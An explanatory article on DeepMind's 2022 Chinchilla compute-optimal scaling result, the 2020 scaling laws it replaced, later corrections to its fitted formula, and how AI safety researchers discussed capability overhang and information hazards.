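# DeepMind's Chinchilla result and what AI safety researchers made of it

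## What was believed about scaling language models before 2022

DeepMind, the London laboratory of Google's parent company, built the language model Chinchilla to test a claim about how to train such models. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the largest language models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. They argued that a smaller model trained on more text would give better results for the same computing budget.

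Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, soon began discussing the result. Some took it as evidence that existing computers could produce more capable systems than anyone had built. Others asked whether DeepMind should have published it, when the supply of training text would run out, or how much to change their forecasts of advanced AI. The starting point for all of these discussions was the rule that DeepMind's result replaced, which researchers at OpenAI, the American company behind the GPT models, had published in January 2020.

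### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probabilities depend on many adjustable numbers inside the model, called parameters, and the model's size (N) is the number of parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The amount of training data (D) is the number of tokens processed this way.

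Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. Suppose a model is given "The cat sat on the" and assigns a probability of 10 per cent to "mat", the actual next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, or about 2.3. If more training raises the probability to 50 per cent, the loss falls to about 0.7. A model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of text. An average of 2.3 is roughly equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The loss never reaches zero because human writing can't be predicted perfectly.

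Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. To estimate C, it is enough to follow one token through the model. In making its prediction the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. The computer then works backwards to find out how to adjust the model. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the numbers that entered the layer. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward step, so the backward step adds 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and for D tokens:

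C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the part that relates a passage's tokens to one another, which grows with the passage's length. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations one by one for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their counts were within 10 per cent of the formula's estimates.

A fixed compute budget therefore forces a choice between a larger model and more training text. Shafkat (2023), in the explainer *Thoughts on Chinchilla*, gives the example of running 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week at half their peak speed, which costs roughly $43,000 and performs about 1.9 × 10²² operations. By the formula, that is enough compute to train a model of 10 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens, one of 20 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, or one of 2 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens. A very small model lacks the capacity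 to learn from so much text, while a very large one is trained on too little text to use its capacity. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for the budget.

Low loss is only a proxy for what users want from a model. Shafkat notes that Google once trained two models with the same compute, and the one with the higher loss did better on practical tasks. On average, though, loss tracks practical performance closely enough for developers to use it for planning.

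### The scaling laws of 2020

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it must decide in advance how to split its compute between parameters and training tokens. To do this, it uses a scaling law, a formula fit to many small training runs that predicts the loss of a large one from its parameter count, training tokens or compute.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Nearly all were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Loss fell as a power law in both the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). When data was plentiful, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, so each doubling of the parameters cut it by about 5 per cent.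 When data was the limit, loss was proportional to D^−0.095, so each doubling of the data cut it by about 6 per cent. A model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect on loss.

From these curves Kaplan and colleagues worked out how best to use a growing compute budget, C. The optimal number of parameters rose as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. For ten times the compute, the exponents give a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later gave these figures as 5.5 and 1.8, while a figure in the original paper rounds them to 5 and 2. For a thousand times the compute, the model would be about 155 times larger but trained on only 6.5 times as much text.

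"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that large models reached a given loss after fewer tokens than small ones did. It therefore seemed wasteful to train a modest model until it stopped improving, as was common, when a larger one could reach the same loss early in its training. The paper's formulas implied that it was most efficient to stop training when the loss was still about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with stopping at 2 per cent above, this required a model 2.7 times larger but used 65 per cent less compute to reach the same loss. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." The exponents in its formulas later turned out to be wrong, largely because of how the researchers had set up and measured their training runs.

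Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the curves, so they could not say when to trust them. They also found a contradiction in their extrapolation. Because the recipe added so little text, at some scale the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), with about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that each figure could be off by a factor of ten. They expected the laws to fail at or before that point, which they described as many orders of magnitude away.

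### What the laboratories built

OpenAI applied the recipe within months. Its model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which records a discussion among researchers, reports that the training text grew from 40 to 570 gigabytes. The number of parameters therefore grew 117-fold, while the amount of text grew 14-fold.

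The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), cites Kaplan and colleagues as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. OpenAI trained eight models for the paper, each on 300 billion tokens. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, was trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter, and the largest on 1.7. More text was available, since training used less than half of the 410 billion tokens in the filtered web crawl that made up most of the collection. The results seemed to confirm the scaling laws, since loss stayed close to the predicted curve over another two orders of magnitude of compute.

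Other companies followed. The model sizes (N) and token counts (D) below come from Hoffmann and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from them, with compute as 6 × N × D.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
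| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

The compute figures are approximate. DeepMind estimated Gopher's training compute at 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs by one method and 6.3 × 10²³ by a more detailed one. Google's dialogue model LaMDA was smaller than Gopher, with 137 billion parameters, but it was trained on 168 billion tokens, so its ratio was similar, at about 1.2 tokens per parameter.

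The number of parameters tripled between the first row and the last, while the number of tokens fell by a tenth. This was partly because many developers copied GPT-3's training setup. It also fit the recipe, under which the number of tokens per parameter falls by about two thirds with every tenfold increase in compute. Under the constants that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted, the best model for Megatron-Turing NLG's compute budget would have had more than 600 billion parameters, so even this model was somewhat small by the standard of 2020.

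Much of the research effort went into making it possible to train such large models. They do not fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide them among many. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) first covers the infrastructure and the method for splitting up the model. DeepMind had trained six models for *Scaling Language Models* (2021), ranging from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion.

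Megatron-Turing NLG's training compute comes to about 9,900 petaflop/s-days, almost exactly the point at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their scaling laws to break down. The match is partly luck, since their estimate was uncertain. Still, within two years the field had come close to that point and was using the same exponents.

### Why a training recipe bears on safety

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic, a safety-focused AI company, saw scaling in February 2022, a month before DeepMind's result. Kaplan and McCandlish were among the co-authors. The paper's thesis is that developers can predict a large model's loss before they train it, but not which particular abilities it will have. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less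 than 1 per cent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model was right 8 per cent of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25 per cent, smaller models in the Gopher family scored below 30 per cent, while Gopher itself scored 60 per cent.

Harmful abilities might appear in the same way, and a developer might not notice them until a user entered an input that triggered them. The predictability of scaling also made investment less risky, because a company could estimate the cost of a better model in advance. Ganguli and colleagues counted GPT-3-scale models from companies in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States, most of which appeared about a year or more after GPT-3. They expected more companies to build "ever-larger models" and to have strong motives for deploying them.

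They treated the recipe for scaling as settled. Developers could improve a model by increasing its size, compute and data "in the correct proportions", which scaling laws could predict accurately. In a footnote to an experiment that tested how well language models predict film ratings, they acknowledged that better algorithms might shift the laws. They extended the experiment's trend to larger models and calculated that a language model would match the best specialised system at 800 trillion parameters.

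If the proportions are wrong, a laboratory can get a better model out of the chips it already has. Safety researchers use the term "capability overhang" for capability that existing hardware or data could yield once someone finds the missing method. Progress normally has to wait for money and new chips, which gives others some time to prepare, but an overhang removes that delay. The jumps in arithmetic suggest that such a gain could bring unexpected abilities. However, those jumps came from models more than ten times larger, and a better split of the same budget is a smaller change.

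The recipe also affects who can train and use language models. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that training a model like GPT-3 cost one to ten million dollars, and the largest models that anyone could download for free at the time had between 6 and 20 billion parameters. Running a trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model a quarter of the size costs about a quarter as much to run. It also needs less memory, so more people can use it. A recipe that calls for more text favours those who can collect it.

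How soon text becomes scarce depends on which scaling rule is right. Under the 2020 exponents, training with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would require 3.5 times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on, or about a trillion tokens. If parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues concluded, it would require ten times as much, or 3 trillion. OpenAI's whole collection for GPT-3 came to about 500 billion tokens.

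The exponents also affect forecasts of when anyone could afford to train a model of the size some ability might require. Under the older exponents, a model ten times larger takes about 23 times the compute. If model size and data scale equally, it takes 100 times the compute, which can move the forecast date by years.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a method that some readers could use to do harm. A scaling rule fits in a sentence, any laboratory with enough chips can apply it, and nobody can withdraw it after publication. The 2020 rule was public and led its readers to train oversized models. Publishing a correction would give all of them the resulting overhang at once, meaning the gains available from using the same computing power better.

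## DeepMind's experiment and the Chinchilla model

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find out how best to split a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens, a question Kaplan and colleagues had asked in 2020. The models had between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters, and were trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The largest was about ten times the size of the largest in the 2020 study. Hoffmann and colleagues analysed the results in three ways, and each analysis suggested that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would be far smaller than Gopher. DeepMind then tested this prediction by using the same budget to train Chinchilla.

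### Why the answer differed from the 2020 one

Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues comes from a setting called the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually start a run with large steps and shrink them according to a schedule. Much of the fall in loss comes late in the run, when the steps are small.

Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for all their models and measured loss along the way. A model on a schedule meant for 130 billion tokens is still taking large steps after 20 billion, so its loss at that point is higher than that of a model whose schedule ended there. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. The likely mechanism is that, at small compute budgets, the loss was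 overstated most for the larger models, which had processed the fewest tokens, so smaller ones appeared to be best. This effect shrank at bigger budgets, so the best size seemed to rise faster than it really did.

DeepMind instead matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. In a separate test, a schedule more than 25 per cent longer than the run clearly worsened the final loss. Most of DeepMind's models also had more than 500 million parameters, while many of those in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. The relation between compute and loss bends slightly as models grow, so results from very small models extrapolate poorly to very large ones.

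### Three ways to find the best split

The first analysis plots each run's loss throughout training against the compute used so far. A small model's loss falls quickly and then levels off, while a large model's takes more compute to come down but ends lower. The lower edge of all the curves together, called the envelope, shows the lowest loss that any run reached for each amount of compute.

To draw this envelope, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times at each size, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. At 1,500 points along the compute axis, they recorded which run had the lowest loss, its model's parameter count and the number of tokens it had processed. Power laws fit to these points showed the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens both rising as C^0.50. Every point on the envelope came from the last 15 per cent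 of a run, which fits the explanation that a model is competitive only when its learning rate has nearly finished falling.

A more direct analysis uses only the final loss of each run. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and spent each one on a range of model sizes up to 16 billion parameters. Within a budget, a model twice as large got half as many tokens. Plotting final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget, with models that were too small on the left and too large on the right. They fit a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best model size, and tracked how that size changed as the budget grew. The best parameter count rose as C^0.49 and the matching token count as C^0.51, where C is the compute budget.

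DeepMind repeated this fixed-budget analysis on two other collections of text. The exponents for model size and number of tokens were 0.50 and 0.50 on C4, a public collection of web pages, and 0.53 and 0.47 on computer code from GitHub. The near-equal growth is therefore not specific to DeepMind's own mixture of text, although on code the best model size grew slightly faster with compute than the number of tokens did.

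Finally, Hoffmann and colleagues fit a single formula to the final losses from both sets of runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fit gave these values:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

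With these exponents, doubling the parameters removes about 21 per cent of the size term, and doubling the tokens removes about 18 per cent of the data term. Neither changes the 1.69. The fitting procedure gives little weight to runs far from the curve, which were mostly small, so the formula fits the larger runs most closely. The formula implies that parameters should rise as C^0.46 and tokens as C^0.54.

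The table shows what each analysis recommends for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. The token count in the last row comes from dividing the budget by six times the model size.

| Analysis | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as | Best size for Gopher's budget | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Nine fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
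| Fitted loss formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion |

The corresponding exponents from 2020 were 0.73 and 0.27, so all three results are much closer to one another than to the older rule. For ten times the compute, the envelope analysis implies 3.2 times as many of both parameters and tokens, while the formula implies 2.9 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens.

However, small differences between exponents produce large differences in the estimates over a long extrapolation. Training a trillion-parameter model optimally would take 21 trillion tokens according to the envelope, 27 trillion according to the fixed budgets and 94 trillion according to the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues call the three sets of estimates similar, which is fair for the exponents but hard to defend for the amount of text. The popular version of their result, about 20 training tokens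 per parameter, follows the two analyses that agree. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this rule of thumb and adds that it is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget. The formula gives about 60 tokens per parameter for the best model at Gopher's budget.

The formula is also the least certain of the three. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed its fitted constants and the very narrow confidence intervals around its exponents.

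Before training a large model, Hoffmann and colleagues directly compared their envelope analysis with the 2020 rule at a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs. The 2020 rule recommended 4.68 billion parameters, and the envelope analysis recommended 2.86 billion. They trained one model of about each size, with the same learning rate, batch size and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. The two recommendations differ by a factor of only 1.6 at this scale, but the gap widens as compute grows, so the error had little effect in 2020 and a large one by the time of Gopher.

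### Deriving the split from the formula

The formula makes it possible to calculate the best split instead of searching for it. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget who makes the model 1 per cent larger has to train it on about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The larger model lowers the loss by 1 per cent of αA/N^α. The missing tokens raise it by 1 per cent of βB/D^β. If the gain is bigger than the cost, the model should grow, and if it is smaller, the model should shrink. At the best split the two are equal:

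αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The budget fixes D once N is known, because D = C/(6N). Putting this into the equation and collecting the N terms gives:

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

Taking the root, and then using D = C/(6N) again, gives the optimal number of parameters and tokens:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G is (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), a constant that does not depend on the budget, so the growth rates depend only on α and β. If α and β were equal, parameters and tokens would both grow as the square root of compute. In the fit, α is slightly larger than β, so the size term shrinks faster than the data term as the model and its training set grow together. Tokens should therefore grow faster than parameters as the budget increases.

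Rounding the values to 0.34 and 0.28 changes the exponents from the reported 0.46 and 0.54 to 0.45 and 0.55, and reduces the best model for Gopher's budget from 40 billion parameters to about 32 billion. At a budget this large, a change of 0.005 in the exponent for N changes the recommended size by about 30 per cent. The formula is a good guide to the direction of an error but only a rough guide to the size of the best model.

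### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters, the top of their range of 40 to 70 billion, for computing efficiency and because of the dataset. At that size it needed 1.4 trillion training tokens, while a model with 40 billion parameters would have needed about 2.4 trillion. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and nearly five times its training tokens.

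Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide. DeepMind trained both on text from MassiveText, its collection of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles. The approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D puts Chinchilla's training compute at 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, about a sixth more than Gopher's, although Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as the same.

The fitted formula shows where the improvement should come from. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

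L = 1.69 + 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28
= 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251
= 1.993

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
= 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163
= 1.937

Shrinking the model raises the predicted loss by 0.031, and the additional text lowers it by 0.088. The net improvement is just under 0.06, which means that Chinchilla should give the correct next token a probability about 6 per cent higher than Gopher does, as a geometric mean. No model can get below a loss of 1.69, and Chinchilla's split removes almost a fifth of Gopher's predicted loss above that level. If Chinchilla did use a sixth more compute than Gopher, that would account for no more than about 0.01 of the improvement under the formula.

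The same calculation gives a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.99 for Megatron-Turing NLG, two other large models of the time. Each company used its own collection of text, so these figures are for models of the same size trained on the same amount of DeepMind's text. Megatron-Turing NLG has nearly twice Gopher's parameters, but its calculated loss is only about 0.003 lower. With 300 billion tokens, the data term alone is 0.251, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.941, slightly above Chinchilla's. That difference is too small to take literally with rounded constants, but the calculation shows how little there was to gain from making models larger without using more than 300 billion tokens.

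According to the formula, Chinchilla itself is somewhat too large. A model with 40 billion parameters, trained with the same compute, would have had a loss of about 1.930, only 0.006 lower than Chinchilla's. The difference is small because loss changes little with model size near the optimum. Missing the best size by a factor of two therefore raises the loss very little, but Gopher missed it by a factor of four to seven.

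On real text, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection that ranges from scientific abstracts to film subtitles. The reduction, measured per byte of text, ran from about 3 per cent on mathematics problems to 16 per cent on old books from Project Gutenberg. The formula gives a reduction of about 3 per cent for MassiveText, at the bottom of this range. Some of the larger gains may not be real. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla, which had four times as much training text as Gopher, is more likely to have been trained on parts of a test, so they put more weight on tests where this is less of a concern, including MMLU.

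The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of these tests. A dash means that the paper lists no comparable result.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | – |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 | – | – |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3 | 71.6 | – | – |
| LAMBADA (final word of a passage) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
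| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples given) | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | – |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 43.6 | 29.5 | – | – |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |

The MMLU result drew the most attention. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 67.6 per cent according to the main text. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted what the best model would score, and their average was 57.1 per cent for June 2022 and 63.4 per cent for June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 forecast in March 2022, about 15 months early, with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used to train an earlier, weaker model.

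The gains were uneven. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. It improved a great deal on questions that require factual knowledge, but little or not at all on two of the common-sense tests. On TruthfulQA it improved by 14 points, although the test's designers had found that better imitation of ordinary text did not make models more truthful. The formula predicts only the change in loss, 0.06, and not which abilities will improve.

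Chinchilla's smaller size also makes it cheaper to run and to adapt to particular tasks.

### How much the comparison proves

The two models differ in more than the split between parameters and tokens. For Chinchilla, DeepMind used a newer version of the algorithm that updates the parameters, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and changed how the software divides text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the first two changes on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they improved the results. They do not estimate how much of Chinchilla's advantage comes from these changes. The comparison at 10²¹ FLOPs is better evidence for the effect of the split because they kept the settings the same, but it involves far smaller models.

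Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that they had only two comparable large-scale runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and no tests at intermediate scales. The largest of the nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Gopher's budget was about 190 times larger, so applying the results from the valleys to it required a large extrapolation. Chinchilla's success is good evidence that Gopher was too big, but it doesn't establish whether the exponent is 0.50 or 0.46, because DeepMind trained no 40-billion-parameter model for comparison.

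DeepMind also trained Chinchilla only once, though luck is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model five times on different random samples of text, and the standard deviation of the final loss was less than 0.003, about a twentieth of the gap the formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla.

A second limit is that all three analyses assume the best model size follows a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The actual points curve slightly downwards at high compute. When Hoffmann and colleagues fit separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the points on the envelope, they got different slopes. They conclude that they may still be overestimating the best size for large models. The curve may also explain why the formula, which fits the larger runs most closely, gives a smaller best size than the other two analyses.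 If the curve continues, developers with very large budgets should use even fewer parameters and more text than the rule of equal growth implies.

The last limit concerns repeated text. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their runs as using less than one epoch, or full pass through the data, and leave training on repeated text to future work. That description fits MassiveText as a whole, but Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included the main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. Given the shares of these sources in the mixture, roughly a tenth of the tokens were repeats. The formula treats every token as new, and the experiments don't show how much a model gains from seeing the same text a second or third time, which becomes important once a developer runs out of new text.

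### Data and risk in DeepMind's account

According to the envelope analysis, a model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, more than twelve times what OpenAI used, and a model with 520 billion parameters should have been trained on 11 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues describe such amounts as far beyond what developers were using and call for more work on collecting data. They speculate that larger datasets help only if the quality is high. They do not estimate how much suitable text exists or when a developer following their rule would run out of it.

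In discussing risk, DeepMind's researchers focus on what the model writes and what its training data contains. Text from the web includes insults, prejudice and private information, and a larger collection will contain more of each. To see whether a better model is also more toxic, they generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without any prompt and scored them with an automatic classifier. The average toxicity score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, a difference they consider negligible. In a test of whether models resolve pronouns correctly regardless of gender, Chinchilla was right 78.3 per cent of the time and Gopher 71.4 per cent. The improvement was 3.2 points for male pronouns and 8.3 for female ones. The paper's conclusion describes Chinchilla as less affected by bias and toxicity than Gopher. The pronoun test partly supports this claim, but the toxicity scores do not.

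DeepMind did not release the model. In the model card, a standard summary of a model's intended uses and limits, DeepMind names its own researchers as the primary users and advises against using Chinchilla in products without further work on safety and fairness. The method had no such restriction, and Hoffmann and colleagues end the paper by presenting its ease of reproduction in new settings as an advantage. They do not discuss the capability overhang that other laboratories could exploit by using the method.

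The public announcement was narrower still. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, a DeepMind blog post dated 12 April, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) presented the finding as a way to avoid wasting resources. They did not mention toxicity, privacy, misuse or the supply of text. The post gives Chinchilla's training data as 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. It ends by suggesting that further simple optimisations might continue to bring large gains.

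## Later checks of the Chinchilla result

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best model size for Gopher's budget in three ways, and their fitted loss formula gave a much smaller model than the other two analyses. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, traced the disagreement to a mistake in how DeepMind had fit the formula. The same year, two other groups examined why Kaplan and colleagues had found such different exponents in 2020, and found that DeepMind's explanation was mostly wrong. Neither correction changed the central result that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Predictions of how much a given amount of compute or text will lower the loss have held up less well.

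### The mistake in the fitted formula

To check the formula, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch needed the final losses of DeepMind's individual training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they describe how they recovered many of them from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper. Each point is one run, its position gives the model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the loss. The researchers converted the figure to a format that lists every point's coordinates and colour, then matched the colours to the scale beside the plot. The scale has 256 colours, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five with unusually high losses, all of which had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter.

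They then fit DeepMind's formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the other 240 runs. The last two rows of the table come from putting each set of constants into the equations for the best split.

| | DeepMind's fit | Epoch's refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (loss with unlimited parameters and data) | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
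| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for parameters, β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |
| Best size for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion | – |
| Training tokens for that model | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion | – |

The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, very close to Chinchilla's actual design of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Epoch's researchers estimate that DeepMind's version of the formula implies about 70. The refit also no longer implies that tokens should grow faster than parameters, since its exponent for parameters is slightly above 0.5, by less than one standard error.

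DeepMind's confidence intervals were suspiciously narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for parameters between 0.454 and 0.455. They estimated this range by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from the runs, refitting the formula to each sample and seeing how much the answer varies. When Epoch's researchers did the same with 4,000 samples, their 80 per cent interval was about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. An interval narrows only with the square root of the number of observations, so DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify its range, and it probably had fewer than 500.

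Epoch could not explain the discrepancy in the first version of its paper, from April 2024. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on DeepMind's paper, then explained it. An algorithm fits the formula by adjusting the five constants until further changes barely reduce the error. DeepMind's program averaged the error over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made each reduction hundreds of times smaller, so the algorithm stopped too early. During bootstrapping, it stopped close to its starting point every time, so the answers hardly varied.

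Rounding added to the problem. DeepMind's paper gives β as 0.28, but Epoch's researchers found the value 0.2849 in comments in the paper's source file. Anyone who calculates with the printed value overestimates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Restoring the missing digits closes most of the gap between the formula and the data, but the remaining error is large enough to change the recommended model size.

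The refit depends on data read off a figure and covers only some of DeepMind's runs. However, Borgeaud's account explains both the poor fit and the narrow intervals, and the new constants agree with DeepMind's two other analyses. The refit therefore makes DeepMind's paper more consistent, though it adds no new training runs.

### Why the 2020 exponents were too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule of the 2020 runs for the difference between their result and that of Kaplan and colleagues. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens. Later work suggests that the difference came mainly from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute.

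Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters, the table of numbers that a model uses to turn each token into a form it can process. The table's size depends on the model's vocabulary and width, so it makes up most of a very small model and a negligible part of a large one. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found from DeepMind's list of models that a model's total parameter count is roughly n + 47,491 × n^(1/3), where n is the number of parameters without embeddings. A model with a million non-embedding parameters therefore has about 5.7 million in total, while one with a billion has about 1.05 billion.

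In the smallest models, the second term dominates, and the total grows only as the cube root of n. The size term in the loss formula, A/N^α, is then proportional to 1/n^(α/3). With Epoch's constants, replacing α with α/3 in β/(α+β) raises the exponent for the best model size from 0.51 to 0.76. As models grow, the embeddings become a negligible share of the total and the exponent returns to 0.51. The two terms are equal at about 10 million non-embedding parameters, well inside the range Kaplan and colleagues studied.

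Pearce and Song tested this by using the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range, then analysing the curves without counting embeddings. The exponent was 0.78 with Epoch's constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent from these training runs was 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were left out. Only the counting differs between these two figures, though the models are far too small to establish how large ones behave.

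In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) studied the question experimentally. In over 900 training runs, they trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text. They first imitated the 2020 setup, then corrected it step by step. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each change.

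| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 experiment | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Cost of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' direct fit gave 0.88. They lowered that figure to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates to its parameters.

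The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the operations this takes. In Porian and colleagues' models, leaving them out understates the compute used by about 10 per cent for the largest models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. As with embeddings, the omission makes small models look smaller and less compute-intensive than they are, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

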